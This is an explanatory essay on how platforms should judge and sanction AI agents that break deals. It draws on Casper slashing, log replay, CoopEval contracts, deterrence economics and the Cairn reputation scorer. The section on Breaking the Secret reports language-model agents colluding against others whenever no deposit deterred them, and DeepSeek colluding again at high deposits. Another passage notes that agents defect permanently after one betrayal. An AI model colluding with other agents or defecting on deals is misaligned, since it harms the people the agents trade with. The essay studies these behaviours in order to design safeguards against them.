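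Under Casper, validators vote on checkpoints, which are every hundredth block of the chain. A signed vote names an earlier checkpoint s, the source, and a later checkpoint t, the target. It also states their heights, h(s) and h(t), counted in checkpoints from the start of the chain. A validator loses its whole deposit if it signs two different votes for which either of these is true:

- h(t1) = h(t2), so both targets are at the same height.
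- h(s1) < h(s2) < h(t2) < h(t1), so one vote lies inside the span of the other. A vote from 5 to 6, for instance, lies inside a vote from 3 to 8.

A checkpoint needs votes from validators who hold two-thirds of all deposits. If two rival checkpoints at the same height both get enough votes, validators with at least a third of the deposits must have voted for both, which breaks the first rule. The second rule stops validators from getting round a final checkpoint by voting for a link that jumps over it. Under these rules, the chain can finalise two conflicting checkpoints only if validators with at least a third of the deposits have left proof that they broke a rule.

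Whoever submits two such votes receives a finder's fee from the confiscated deposit, set at 4% in the version that *Incentives in Ethereum's Hybrid Casper Protocol* (2019) describes. The fee rewards people for searching, because the software ignores invalid submissions, including any accusation without the two signatures. If the judge relied on testimony, paying accusers would be reckless because it would reward framing. The same version takes part or all of the offender's deposit, and takes more when other validators have recently lost theirs, because many offences at once put the whole chain at greater risk.

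Buterin and Griffith also chose offences that could be proved from the votes alone. Earlier versions of Casper had four punishable acts, and they dropped two so that a violation would not depend on the state of the chain. Two votes that fit a forbidden pattern are a violation regardless of any message from anyone else.

The phone market lacks this property as long as a buyer can cancel in a private message, which is how a provoker traps an honest seller. The platform could fix this with a rule that an accepted offer binds the seller until a fixed date unless the buyer signs a release, much as clients release storage in PeerReview's example. A seller who receives an unsigned cancellation would know it doesn't count, and would wait for the release or the date before selling to anyone else. Some honest sellers would lose a sale while waiting, but it would be much harder for a rival to trick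 them into a punishable act.

### Stolen keys, random outputs and vague norms

A signature proves that someone used a key, but not who used it. *Combining GHOST and Casper* (2020), which uses similar rules in a fuller design for Ethereum, proves that a validator that follows the protocol never breaks those rules by accident. The proof doesn't cover an operator who starts a backup machine with the same key while the first is still running, and so signs two conflicting votes with no dishonest purpose. It also doesn't cover a thief who copies the key and signs conflicting votes deliberately. A thief who is also a validator could then submit those votes and collect the finder's fee.

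The owner of a stolen key faces evidence that anyone can check and is very hard to rebut. PeerReview counts a hijacked node as faulty, which makes sense when the aim is to isolate a machine, but much less sense when the penalty falls on its owner. In the invented market, convicting only on proof becomes worse than convicting nobody once false proof exists against more than about 1 in 630 honest agents.

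Replaying logs is also difficult because agents built on language models are not usually deterministic. The model typically picks each token, a word or part of a word, at random from the likely options. A witness who replayed an honest agent's log might therefore get a different reply and wrongly expose the agent. Haeberlen and colleagues handle randomness in ordinary programs by logging it. A program usually computes its random numbers from a starting number called a seed, so a witness who knows the seed can reproduce them. The log can also record the time of each event and the order in which parallel tasks finish.

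This isn't quite enough for language models. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) notes that running the same model twice often gives different results because of harmless numerical noise. Its method gives a trusted copy of the model the same seed and measures how far the provider's tokens diverge from the copy's predictions. Within 300 tokens, it distinguished a compressed 4-bit version of a model from the genuine one with an AUC above 0.999, meaning that a randomly chosen output from the compressed model looked more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one more than 99.9% of the time. That is very strong evidence, but it comes as a score, so someone must decide how much divergence is enough to convict, a choice that contradictory signatures don't require.

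Even a perfect replay shows only that a certain model with certain instructions produced the messages in the log, while the judge has to decide who defected. If the owner told the agent to exploit buyers, the replay will reproduce the exploitation and reveal no discrepancy. The witnesses would also have to read the instructions, which might include the lowest price the seller will take. Haeberlen and colleagues advise leaving private information out of the part that witnesses replay, but then the witnesses can't check anything that depends on it.

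Some norms, such as "do not mislead buyers", can't be written as a reference program the way a rule about lending 10 units of storage can. Haeberlen and colleagues describe this as the gap between the letter and the spirit of the law. Suppose a shared storage system lets users declare how much space they will contribute, and zero is a valid answer. A user who takes space and declares zero defeats the purpose of the system without breaking any rule, so PeerReview can't expose that user.

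Facts outside the network are also hard to prove. A faulty weather station might report a light breeze as a gale, and only other stations or a satellite could reveal the error. Another version of *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection* gives the example of a storage node that claims its disk is full. Similarly, if a seller's agent describes a cracked phone as undamaged, its signature proves what it wrote but not the phone's condition. An agent that never replies leaves no contradiction, so PeerReview can only mark it as suspected.

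### Agreeing on checkable terms in advance

Defenders of proof can reply that agents don't have to leave their norms vague. If the storage system sets a minimum contribution, witnesses can expose anyone who refuses to store that much. Two agents making a single deal can likewise agree on terms that software can check and attach payments to those terms.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested whether agents can manage this in simple games, and compared contracts with three other ways to sustain cooperation. They had six LLMs play one another, counting one model twice because they ran it with and without reasoning. Each agent's instructions were to maximise its own points. There were four games:

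- the Prisoner's Dilemma;
- a public goods game, in which three players choose whether to pay into a shared pot;
- a trust game, in which one player chooses whether to invest more money with another, who chooses whether to share the returns;
- the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two sellers are each tempted to undercut the other's price.

Each player proposes a contract that sets a payment for every possible move. The players vote on the proposals, and the winning contract takes effect only if they all sign it. In CoopEval's Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators earn 2 points each and two defectors earn 1 each, while a lone defector earns 3 and its partner earns 0. If a contract makes any defector pay the other player 2 points, defecting against a cooperator earns 1 point instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the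 other does.

Of the other mechanisms, mediation lets players hand their move to a mediator that follows a public plan, such as cooperating if everyone delegates and defecting otherwise. Under repetition, the same players stay together for many rounds. Under reputation, each player gets a new partner every round and sees that partner's recent history.

The table adds scores for the other mechanisms to the reputation scores given earlier, on the same scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (full cooperation). The last column shows the average score after a simulated competition in which models that earn more gradually replace those that earn less. Tewolde and colleagues could not sensibly calculate this average for reputation.

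| Mechanism | Average score | Score after competition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, with the histories of earlier partners | 0.227 | – |
| Reputation, with the partner's own history only | 0.321 | – |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

So the agents could write useful contracts, sign them and act on them. But contracts did not come first in every game. In the trust game, where full cooperation earns 10 points, agents averaged 9.3 with repetition and 8.7 with contracts. Tewolde cautions that versions other than those tested could produce a different ranking.

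A contract can also be a bad deal for an agent that signs it. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned an average of 1.14, more than if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56, with wide variation between games. A judge that checked only whether each agent made the agreed payments would not flag lopsided terms.

In CoopEval, the software recorded every move exactly and made the payments itself, so no agent could deny a move, file a false complaint or use a stolen key. The agents in the reputation games also had accurate records, so false accusations can't explain why reputation did so much worse than contracts. Tewolde and colleagues say in a footnote that reputation systems require all the other players to judge a dispute correctly, but their games contained no such disputes, and they leave deceptive opponents to later work. The results support the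 claim that agents cooperate more when known payments follow automatically from their moves, but we can't tell from them whether a judge that demands proof does better than one that weighs testimony.

Outside a game, someone also has to report what happened. The buyer and seller of the phone could agree that the seller pays $20 unless a courier signs for the parcel by Friday. The judge could check the courier's signature without trusting either of them, but the signature proves only that the courier reported receiving a parcel. For the condition of the phone, they might need a signed report from a repair shop, which could cost too much for a $200 sale. Both cases still rely on testimony, but the buyer and seller would have chosen the witness together before any dispute, and a rival could not add its own complaint afterwards.

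## The view that the standard should be chosen for the behaviour it produces

Contracts worked well in CoopEval because the players knew the consequences of each move before they made it. A standard of proof can influence agents in the same way. If sellers learn that a platform convicts only on signed proof, they may start cheating in ways that leave none. They may also see little point in keeping their deals if a single complaint is enough to convict them anyway. Many economists who study law would therefore have the platform choose its standard based on how agents will behave once they know it. The invented market of 1,000 agents had 50 defectors whatever rule the judge followed, but these economists would expect that number to change with the rule.

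Gary Becker set out the basic economic model of deterrence in 1968, and John Harris added false convictions to it in 1970. Ivan Png modelled false convictions and false acquittals together in 1986. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, recount this history and derive the condition under which a person obeys the law.

### When keeping an agreement pays

Suppose an agent can gain g by defecting, and a sanction would cost it S. Let d be the probability that the judge sanctions it if it defects, and f the probability that the judge sanctions it if it doesn't. Defecting is worth g − dS on average, and cooperating is worth −fS. An agent that cares only about its average payoff cooperates when

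g ≤ (d − f) × S.

Missed detections and false convictions both reduce the largest gain from cheating that the sanction can deter. False convictions have this effect because an honest agent that may lose its standing anyway has less to lose by cheating. Png's result is that one more percentage point of either error weakens deterrence by the same amount.

The table applies the condition to the invented market, with the same witness rates as before and a sanction of 100.

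| The judge convicts on | Largest gain deterred, framing rare | Largest gain deterred, framing cheap | Honest agents convicted out of 950, framing cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One witness | 78 | 60 | 190 |
| Two witnesses of two | 64 | 60 | 38 |
| Three witnesses of four | 82 | 79 | 26 |
| Four witnesses of four | 41 | 41 | 1.5 |
| Self-verifying proof only | 30 | 30 | 0.1 |

When framing is easy, convicting on one report deters defections that gain up to 60, twice as much as convicting on proof alone, but the judge then convicts 190 honest agents. Requiring two reports deters just as much and convicts only 38. The two rules differ only when the first witness reports the seller and the second stays silent. The report is four times as probable if the seller defected, and the silence is four times as probable if it didn't, so together they leave the odds of defection unchanged. Convicting in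 those cases raises the chance of convicting an honest seller, f, by as much as the chance of convicting a defector, d, so it adds no deterrence.

A judge designed only to maximise deterrence would convict at any likelihood ratio above one, that is, whenever the evidence was more probable for a defector than for an honest agent, regardless of the base rate. The cost-based threshold for the same market required a ratio of 190. Kaplow also judges standards by their effects on behaviour, but he doesn't recommend a threshold as low as one. In *Burden of Proof* he weighs the deterrence of harmful acts against the chilling of harmless ones, which people give up for fear that a court will mistake them for harmful ones.

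How strict the standard should be then depends on how many agents would cheat if they stood to gain. Suppose some of the 1,000 agents are open to temptation, with possible gains spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the rest never cheat. Framing an agent takes little effort. Each defection does 1 unit of harm to others, whether or not the judge catches it, and each false conviction does 10. If only 50 agents are open to temptation, convicting on proof alone leads to 36 units of harm in total, and convicting when three of four witnesses agree leads to 280. If all 1,000 are, proof alone leads to 700 and the three-witness rule to 423. Among the rules in the table, proof alone does the least harm while fewer than about 130 agents are open to temptation, requiring all four witnesses to agree does the least from there to about 590, and requiring three of four does the least beyond that. Someone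 who thinks that most agents keep their deals out of habit or training can accept these sums and still insist on proof. The sums assume that the witnesses err independently.

### Whether the two errors really count equally

Png's result holds for agents that care only about average outcomes. Rizzolli and Stanca show that if people are averse to risk, the prospect of a false conviction discourages honesty more than the chance of escape encourages theft. A missed detection lets a thief keep extra money, while a false conviction takes money from someone who has gained nothing, and the same sum usually matters more to the poorer of the two. *In dubio pro reo* (Nicita and Rizzolli, 2014) adds further psychological reasons of this kind and uses them to justify a stricter standard in criminal than in civil cases.

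Henrik Lando argued in 2006 that some false convictions don't weaken deterrence at all. Someone wrongly convicted of another person's crime could have suffered the same mistake whether or not they had committed a crime of their own, so the risk doesn't affect their choice to commit one. The same can be true of framing. If a rival invents a complaint against a seller regardless of how the seller treats its other buyers, cheating those buyers doesn't change the seller's risk of being framed. But when the judge blames the wrong agent for a real defection, the real defector often escapes, which lowers d.

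Isaac Ehrlich suggested in 1982 that false convictions could strengthen deterrence, because onlookers may mistake them for correct ones. Agents that read a public list of sanctions could easily make that mistake. The effect would last only until honest agents noticed how often the judge had wrongly sanctioned them.

Sanctions are also expensive. Rizzolli and Saraceno (2013) argue that the cost of punishing is enough to justify a bias against false convictions, even if nobody considers them worse than missed detections. Both errors weaken deterrence, but a false conviction also adds the expense of punishing someone. This expense is obvious for prisons. When a platform suspends a seller, the losses include those of buyers who can no longer trade with that seller.

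A platform might try to avoid the trade-off by keeping a strict standard and raising the sanction. Convicting only on proof, with a sanction of 200, would in theory deter defections that gain up to 60, as much as the one-witness rule does with a sanction of 100. This fails if an owner can abandon a sanctioned agent and open a new account for 50, because no sanction then costs the owner more than 50.

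People may also not respond to penalties as the arithmetic predicts. In *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt*, Baumann and Friehe ran a laboratory game in which some players could take money from others and third parties decided whether to punish them. Potential takers responded strongly to the probability of punishment but not to its size. A speeding game by DeAngelo and Charness points the other way. *Judicial Error and Cooperation* (Markussen, Putterman and Tyran, 2014) reports that severe but unlikely punishment deterred players of that game more than milder, likelier punishment with the same average cost. A platform that plans to offset a strict standard with larger penalties would need to test whether its own users respond to them.

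### Honest agents can leave

The deterrence condition assumes that every agent stays in the market. An honest agent that earns v from trading will stay only if v is at least fS. Under the one-witness rule with cheap framing, fS is 20, so an honest seller that earns 15 is better off leaving. A dishonest seller that also earns 15 from trading but could gain 70 by cheating would stay and cheat, because 15 + 70 − 80 leaves it with 5.

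A stricter standard affects the honest seller's decision much more than it affects deterrence. Requiring two witnesses reduces fS from 20 to 4, and requiring proof reduces it to 0.01. Sellers can also stay but avoid the kinds of trade that attract complaints, for example by refusing offers from new buyers.

In *Information-sensitive Leviathans*, Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2016) let players in a cooperation game move between groups with different systems of punishment. The popularity of a central punishing authority depended on how well players could observe one another's contributions and on whether the authority avoided punishing cooperators.

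### When a false report pays

So far the rate of false reports has been a fixed property of the market. But accusers respond to the standard too. Suppose a rival gains b if the judge accepts its false report, which happens with probability a. Filing costs c, and the rival pays a penalty F if the judge rejects the report. The false report pays when

a × b > c + (1 − a) × F, which rearranges to a > (c + F)/(b + F).

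Suppose a false report gains the liar 10 if the judge accepts it (b) and costs 0.1 to make (c). With no penalty, lying is worthwhile if the judge accepts more than 1 in 100 false reports. With a penalty of 20 for each rejected report, the judge would have to accept more than 67 in 100. On the ERC-8004 registry, posting costs little and the ERC-8004 standard doesn't penalise clients for false scores, so lying can be worthwhile even when the chance of success is tiny.

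A penalty for rejected reports deters no one under a rule that convicts on a single report, because the judge never rejects any. Suppose the judge requires two witnesses, and the second is an honest stranger who mistakenly reports an honest seller 2% of the time. The rival's false report then succeeds with probability 0.02 and earns it 0.2 on average, which still exceeds the filing cost of 0.1. Any penalty above about 0.1 makes the lie unprofitable. But if the rival also controls the second account, its reports always succeed, and it never incurs the penalty, however large.

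The penalty also falls on honest witnesses whose reports the judge rejects. Under the two-witness rule, a cheated buyer whose story is true gets support from the other witness with probability 0.8. If a conviction is worth 10 to the buyer, through a refund for instance, the buyer gains by reporting at any penalty below 39.5. A bystander who saw the same double promise has much less to gain. If a conviction is worth only 0.5 to it, a penalty of 1.5 is enough to deter it from reporting.

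One witness's silence can then lead another to stay silent. Suppose a penalty of 20 drives away enough bystanders that the second witness supports the cheated buyer only 40% of the time. The buyer can expect to gain 4 and lose 12.1 by reporting, so it gives up too. With nobody willing to report, the two-witness rule does not deter defection. A penalty of 1 would have discouraged the lone false accuser without driving away the bystander.

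The platform could reduce this harm by imposing the penalty only when it finds that a report was false, not when the evidence falls short. Honest witnesses would then risk much less, but so would a framer that confined its lies to private messages nobody else could check.

### Threats, bribes and silence

Someone who can make a false report can also demand payment for not making it. In "Corruption and Optimal Law Enforcement" (2001), A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell model enforcement officers who may take bribes from the guilty, extort money from the innocent by threatening to frame them, or actually frame them. All three weaken deterrence. Suppose a witness to every sale charges 50 to keep quiet about a real double promise and 20 not to invent one. A seller then loses only 30 more by cheating than by being honest, although the official sanction is 100.

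Polinsky and Shavell recommend the highest possible penalties for bribery and framing but none for extortion. An officer who faces a penalty for extortion may frame the victim instead, and the victim then suffers the full sanction, which is worse than the payment the officer would have extorted. Rewarding officers for each violation they report makes bribes less attractive to them, but it also encourages framing.

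The advice about extortion comes from a model of officers hired by the state, and it is hard to follow in an open market. On a platform where any account can report any seller, tolerating extortion would attract more extorters. It would be safer to make the threat nearly worthless by lowering the chance that a false report succeeds. With a sanction of 100, cutting that chance from 0.2 to 0.001 would reduce the most a seller would pay to avoid a false report from 20 to 0.1.

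Real defectors can threaten witnesses too. In "Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing" (2019), Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel consider an authority that depends on reports it can't verify. A wrongdoer threatens to retaliate against a possible informant if the authority intervenes. If the authority intervenes when, and only when, it receives a report, the wrongdoer can infer from an intervention that the informant spoke. The wrongdoer can then frighten the informant into silence, and never has to carry out the threat as long as the informant stays silent.

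To protect informants from retaliation, Chassang and Padró i Miquel propose making intervention depend less on reports. Suppose a platform investigates 50% of the sellers that a buyer reports and 10% of the others. A seller that retaliates after every investigation will sometimes punish a buyer who kept quiet. Reporting raises the buyer's risk of retaliation by 40 percentage points, compared with 100 if the platform investigates every reported seller and nobody else. They recommend first getting informants to speak, then increasing enforcement without making each intervention reveal more about whether someone reported.

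In their model, a lack of complaints is also unreliable evidence of honesty, since the most feared sellers may attract the fewest. But the remedy requires the authority to intervene against some people nobody has reported, many of them innocent. It is tolerable to inspect people at random for that purpose but not to convict them at random, so this advice applies to the platform's decision to investigate and doesn't settle how much evidence it needs to convict.

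### Deposits for accusers

*Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas in a proposal to prevent collusion among AI-controlled robots, such as a group having one robot block others from their work. Each agent pays an honesty deposit when it joins. A member of a colluding group can report the others before they carry out their plan by putting down a second deposit of equal size. If the manager confirms the report, the reporter gets its money back and receives the honesty deposits of the agents it exposed. If not, it loses the reporting deposit.

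The reporter stays anonymous through a ring signature, a digital signature that proves a member of a group signed a message without revealing which one. This addresses retaliation more directly than random investigations do. It protects the reporter when any of ten robots could have made the report, but it would do little for the buyer of the phone, because the seller knows who was waiting for it.

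Liu and colleagues calculate the average payoff from a false report as

p × r − (1 − p) × D,

where p is the probability that the manager wrongly accepts it, r the reward and D the deposit. This is the accuser's condition with no filing cost. They argue that lying doesn't pay if the deposit is large enough. But under their own rules the reward consists of the deposits of the accused, so a larger deposit raises the reward in proportion. If a false accuser names k agents, the reward is kD, and lying pays whenever p is above 1/(k + 1). That is 0.5 for an accusation against one agent and 0.2 for an accusation against four, whatever the size of the deposit. A framer would therefore want to accuse as many agents as it plausibly could. Capping the reward would remove this incentive, although it would also weaken the incentive to expose large conspiracies.

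The protection against false reports thus depends on p being small. Liu and colleagues assume this, along with an honest manager and agents that respond rationally to payoffs. The manager checks a report by watching whether the accused go on to do what the reporter predicted. This is a strong test for a plan that nobody has carried out yet, and the manager doesn't have to judge between two accounts of the past. But it can't help the buyer who learns of a double promise after the phone has gone to someone else. A report made after the damage also earns nothing under these rules.

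Liu and colleagues simulated 10 agents, up to 5 of them colluding, and set both deposits at ten tasks' pay. In the runs with one honest reporter and two liars, the manager accepted the honest report and rejected the false ones. The liars ended with about 6,000 units each, compared with 7,000 for honest agents, a difference equal to one lost deposit. The simulation therefore confirms that lying leaves agents worse off when the manager detects it. Liu and colleagues didn't test removing only the reporting deposit, but they argue that false reports would then flood the system.

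Their tests of language models bear more directly on whether AI agents respond to penalties at all. With no honesty deposit, all three models always colluded. With random sampling turned off, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped colluding at a deposit of 1,000 units and DeepSeek-V3.2 stopped at 2,000. With high randomness, eliminating nearly all collusion took deposits of between 3,000 and 4,000. Without rewards for reporting, DeepSeek's collusion rate rose again at very high deposits and reached 53% at 4,000, which the deterrence condition wouldn't predict.

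A deposit that deters collusion can also deter honest agents from joining, since they lose it if someone frames them successfully. Liu and colleagues recommend a deposit of 2,000 units, so an agent must put up the pay from twenty tasks before it earns anything.

### What people do when judges make mistakes

In experiments with people, researchers can set the rates of both errors and see which does more harm. Rizzolli and Stanca had 192 students in Milan play a theft game. In the basic version, a player with 10 euros could steal another 10 from a partner. A thief who was caught paid a fine of 10 but kept the stolen money, so theft and honesty paid the same when the judge made no errors.

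In the first study, 48 students played every version:

| Thieves who escape | Honest players fined | Players who stole |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 29.2% |
| 50% | 0% | 81.3% |
| 0% | 50% | 86.5% |
| 25% | 25% | 77.1% |

In each version with errors, stealing earned 5 euros more than honesty on average, and the theft rates in those versions were similar, much as Png's result implies. In the second study, 144 other students each made a single choice in one version. The gap was larger, with 75.0% stealing when half the thieves escaped and 91.7% when half the honest players had to pay the fine.

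Rizzolli and Stanca then checked whether players were reacting to injustice or to risk. When honest players might have to pay the fine, honesty left them with 0 or 10 euros and stealing guaranteed 10. When thieves might escape, honesty guaranteed 10 euros and stealing brought 10 or 20. Players in the first case were therefore poorer and risked their money by staying honest, so the researchers ran two more versions with different starting sums. Players who started with nothing stole 94.4% of the time when thieves might escape, and players who started with 20 euros stole 77.8% of the time when honest players might have to pay. The poorer players stole more under either kind of error, and the apparent extra harm from false convictions disappeared. The second study had only 36 players in each version, so it could have missed a small effect.

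Markussen and colleagues found the same near-equality in a larger experiment with 390 economics students in Copenhagen, who played in groups of five. Each student had 20 points to keep or put into a common pot, and every point in the pot returned 0.3 points to each member of the group. A fine then took 60% or 80% of the points a student kept. The higher fine made contributing the better choice for a selfish player, and when the judge made no errors, students contributed 17.3 points on average. The researchers then introduced errors at a rate of 25% or 50%, so that some full contributors were fined or some free riders were not.

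Contributions fell by between 23% and 42%. The two errors reduced contributions by about the same amount in three of the four combinations of fine and error rate. In the fourth, with the higher fine and the higher error rate, students contributed 1.7 points less when the risk was a false conviction. In seven of the eight cases the researchers compared, sanctions with errors left students worse off than no sanctions. A judge that errs this often can raise contributions and still reduce earnings, because the fines use up money.

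The same students thought false convictions were more unfair than missed detections, and they were willing to pay to have missed detections instead. But they offered no more than a player who cared only about income should have offered. A false fine costs an honest player money, while a missed fine costs the guilty player nothing, so even a selfish student has reason to prefer a judge that misses free riders. The students' choices therefore support some bias against false convictions, but they do not show any special aversion to injustice.

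In both experiments a computer imposed the fines. When people decide whom to punish, unreliable information can do more damage. In *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni ran a similar game in Bonn in 2009 with 192 people in groups of four, over ten rounds. Each player saw a report of what the others had contributed, and the report was accurate 100%, 90% or 50% of the time. A player could then pay 1 unit to take 3 from someone else.

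Players punished more often when reports were less reliable, although the researchers had expected people to punish less when they were less sure. They punished on 12.8% of occasions with perfect reports, 17.5% with slightly unreliable ones and 25.2% when half the reports were wrong. Individual punishments became a little milder, but total punishment still rose. With perfect reports, groups achieved 56% of the possible gains from cooperation. With half the reports wrong, they achieved 10%, compared with 44% for groups that had equally unreliable reports but no power to punish.

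Punishment helped less when even 10% of reports were wrong. In the last five rounds, groups with perfect reports achieved 69% of the possible gains, and groups with slightly unreliable ones achieved 44%, which was not reliably better than having no punishment. This was partly because of how people responded to being punished. Low contributors gave about 0.7 units more in the next round for each punishment point they received, while players who had contributed at least the average gave about 0.5 less.

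Grechenig and colleagues conclude that high standards of proof are probably best where information is poor. Their comparison supports the more limited claim that having no punishment can be better than allowing punishment without any standard of proof. They didn't test a rule that required, say, matching reports from two players before anyone could punish.

In a longer version of such a game, Attila Ambrus and Ben Greiner (2012) varied how severe punishment could be. With accurate records, players' average earnings rose as the available punishment became more severe. With inaccurate records, they earned less when the available punishment was moderate than when it was absent or very severe. So a platform with unreliable records can't safely assume that a moderate sanction is a cautious compromise.

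### From students to AI agents

The deterrence condition may describe some AI agents better than students. CoopEval's agents mostly cooperated once contracts made it in their interest. But an agent can respond to d and f only if it knows them. The students read the error rates in their instructions, while a seller's agent would have to estimate them from a few published verdicts. A language model may also follow its training or its owner's orders regardless of the payoffs. Deterrence then has to work through the owner, who can change the orders or switch models after a sanction.

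False convictions did extra harm in Milan because the students were averse to risk, and the owners of AI agents may not be. A company with 1,000 agents can treat false convictions as a running cost, as an insurer treats claims, so false convictions and false acquittals should affect its choices about equally. Someone who gets most of their income from their only agent is more like the students. Applying the same standard to all sellers will therefore harm small ones more, and may drive them out of the market first.

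Wrongful sanctions could also provoke AI agents more than they provoked people. The players in Bonn reduced their contributions somewhat after undeserved punishment, whereas language-model agents in the experiments that Ren and colleagues cite often defected permanently after one betrayal. If agents react to a false conviction in the same way, convicting an honest agent would often turn it into a real defector.

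## The view that suspicion should lower trust by degrees

A platform could avoid turning honest agents into defectors by convicting only on strong evidence and responding to weaker evidence with small precautions. It might hold a buyer's payment until the item arrives, or rank the seller lower in search results. On this view, a reputation score is a forecast of how an agent's next deal will go. A forecast doesn't require a verdict of guilty or innocent, so it can take into account a complaint that is far too weak to justify a suspension.

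The cost formula supports this view once the judge has more than two options. Suppose holding a payment costs the seller $20 in delay and fees, whether or not the seller is honest, and saves the buyer $200 if the seller is a defector. If p is the probability that the seller is a defector, holding the payment is worthwhile when p × 200 > 20, so the threshold is 0.10. In the invented market where framing is easy, that probability is 0.17 if one witness has reported the seller and about 0.01 if that witness stayed silent. The platform should therefore hold payments to reported sellers and pay the others at once, even though 0.17 is far below the 0.91 required to suspend a seller.

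If each of the 1,000 sellers makes one sale, the witnesses report 40 defectors and 190 honest sellers. Holding those 230 payments costs $4,600 and saves buyers $8,000. Holding payments would cost more than it saves if witnesses reported more than about 38% of honest sellers.

False reports could well rise to that level, because a small sanction is easy to trigger. If every report has some effect, there are no rejected reports to penalise. A rival that gains even $1 from a competitor's delay then profits from a report that costs a few cents to file. A graded system therefore has to limit the effect of any one report.

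### How Cairn turns ratings into a score

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, a September 2026 paper from researchers at the University of Chicago and Argonne National Laboratory, describes Cairn, a shared memory for agents that sets such a limit. An agent looks up a tool, a data source or another agent before using it, and afterwards submits a rating s between 0 (harmful) and 1 (flawless). Each rating also has a weight w, which is 1 if the rater used the thing directly and 0.5 if it only inspected it.

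For each agent, Cairn stores two numbers, α and β, which roughly count good and bad experiences. Both start at 1. Together they define a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a rate, such as how often an agent succeeds. When a new rating arrives t days after the last one, Cairn first shrinks the old evidence:

α becomes 1 + (α − 1) × 2^(−t/3), and β becomes 1 + (β − 1) × 2^(−t/3).

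Every rating therefore loses half its weight in three days. Cairn then adds w × s to α and w × (1 − s) to β. To report a score, it calculates

- the average, μ = α/(α + β);
- the amount of evidence, n = α + β − 2;
- the confidence, c = n/(n + 3);
- the composite score, c × μ + (1 − c) × 0.5.

The last step, shrinkage, pulls the score toward 0.5, and pulls harder when there is little evidence. An agent with no ratings has a composite score of 0.5, but its confidence of 0 distinguishes it from an agent with a long, mediocre record.

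Suppose a new agent's first rating is the worst possible, with s = 0 and w = 1. Then α stays at 1 and β rises to 2, so μ is 1/3. The amount of evidence is 1 and the confidence is 1/4. The composite is 1/4 × 1/3 + 3/4 × 1/2, or 0.458. This rating lowers the score by about 0.04, whereas one extreme entry on the ERC-8004 registry could ruin an agent with more than 1,500 good ratings.

The same formulas give the effect of several worst ratings that arrive together, and of the silence that follows:

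| Worst ratings for a new agent | Composite at once | After 3 days | After 9 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.458 | 0.486 | 0.499 |
| 3 | 0.350 | 0.429 | 0.491 |
| 10 | 0.179 | 0.277 | 0.443 |

A framer who wants to keep an honest agent's score low has to keep posting bad ratings. But a real defector with ten bad ratings can stop trading for nine days and return with a score close to that of a newcomer with one complaint. Honest agents that trade rarely are also hurt. Ten fresh perfect ratings give an agent a composite of 0.82, but after nine days without another rating, the agent's confidence is below 0.3, and by default Cairn stops recommending it.

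### What Cairn's simulations found

Cairn's developers tested the scorer on simulated agents that chose a partner, asked it to do a task and then rated it. Honest agents always answered correctly and rated truthfully. Others answered wrongly every time, colluded, or behaved well for a while and then badly. The simulations used 5 instead of 3 in the confidence formula, which makes bad ratings lower an agent's score more slowly. One worst-possible rating moves a new agent to 0.472 rather than 0.458, so the results may not carry over exactly to the published design.

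Some agents were honest but faulty, and answered correctly only some of the time. Their final scores differed from their true success rates by 0.017 on average, which supports the claim that the score is a forecast. It also shows that Cairn forecasts failure from any cause, not just defection. When the developers had a language model rate comments by 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, the model marked down the low scorers mostly for self-promotion and lack of effort, not for attacks. A platform that suspends agents for defection has to distinguish dishonesty from carelessness, even though a buyer may not care about the difference.

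Slanderers in the simulation gave every other agent a rating of 0. False convictions of honest agents were very rare while slanderers were a clear minority, but rose abruptly as they approached half the population, until nearly every honest agent was convicted. If honest raters give an honest agent 1 and slanderers give it 0, its average rating is the share of ratings that come from honest raters. Shrinkage moves that average toward 0.5 but never past it. With plenty of ratings, a judge that condemns any agent below 0.5 therefore clears almost every honest agent when 40% of ratings are slander and condemns almost every one when 60% are.

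Counting only false convictions leaves out some of the damage that a minority of slanderers can do. When 30% of its ratings are slander, an honest agent with many ratings scores about 0.7, the same as an agent that fails in three deals out of ten. No one has convicted it, but it loses trade wherever buyers choose by score. The damage depends on the slanderers' share of one agent's ratings, so they don't need to be a majority of the market. A single rival with six accounts can outvote a small seller's five honest customers. Cairn requires a key to submit ratings, which prevents this only if keys are hard to get in bulk or the platform also weighs the reliability of raters.

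The most striking result concerns what agents did with the scores. The developers measured how well Cairn detected agents that always answered wrongly, using a statistic called F1. It combines precision, the share of flagged agents that really are bad, with recall, the share of bad agents that the system flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is 1 when the system makes no errors and close to 0 when either precision or recall is. If a system never flags an honest agent, an F1 of 0.07 means that it catches fewer than 4% of the bad ones. Cairn's results depended on how agents chose their partners:

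| How agents chose partners | F1 |
|---|---|
| At random, ignoring scores | 1.00 |
| With probability proportional to score | 0.94 |
| Only partners with a composite of at least 0.5 and a confidence of at least 0.2 | 0.07 |

The hard filter stopped agents from dealing with low scorers, so nobody produced the ratings that would have confirmed or corrected those scores. Choosing partners in proportion to their scores let suspects keep a little trade, which was enough to detect most of them. An agent flagged under that rule lost most of its trade, gradually regained trust as its ratings faded, cheated again and was soon flagged again. Each of these tests leaves someone with a failed deal, which may be acceptable for a $200 phone but not for a sale that could ruin the buyer.

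F1 measures how well the filter's labels match the truth, not how much the agents lost, so the filter may still have protected the agents that used it. F1 also gives a false conviction the same weight as a missed detection, so a platform that considers false convictions ten times worse would need separate figures for the two errors.

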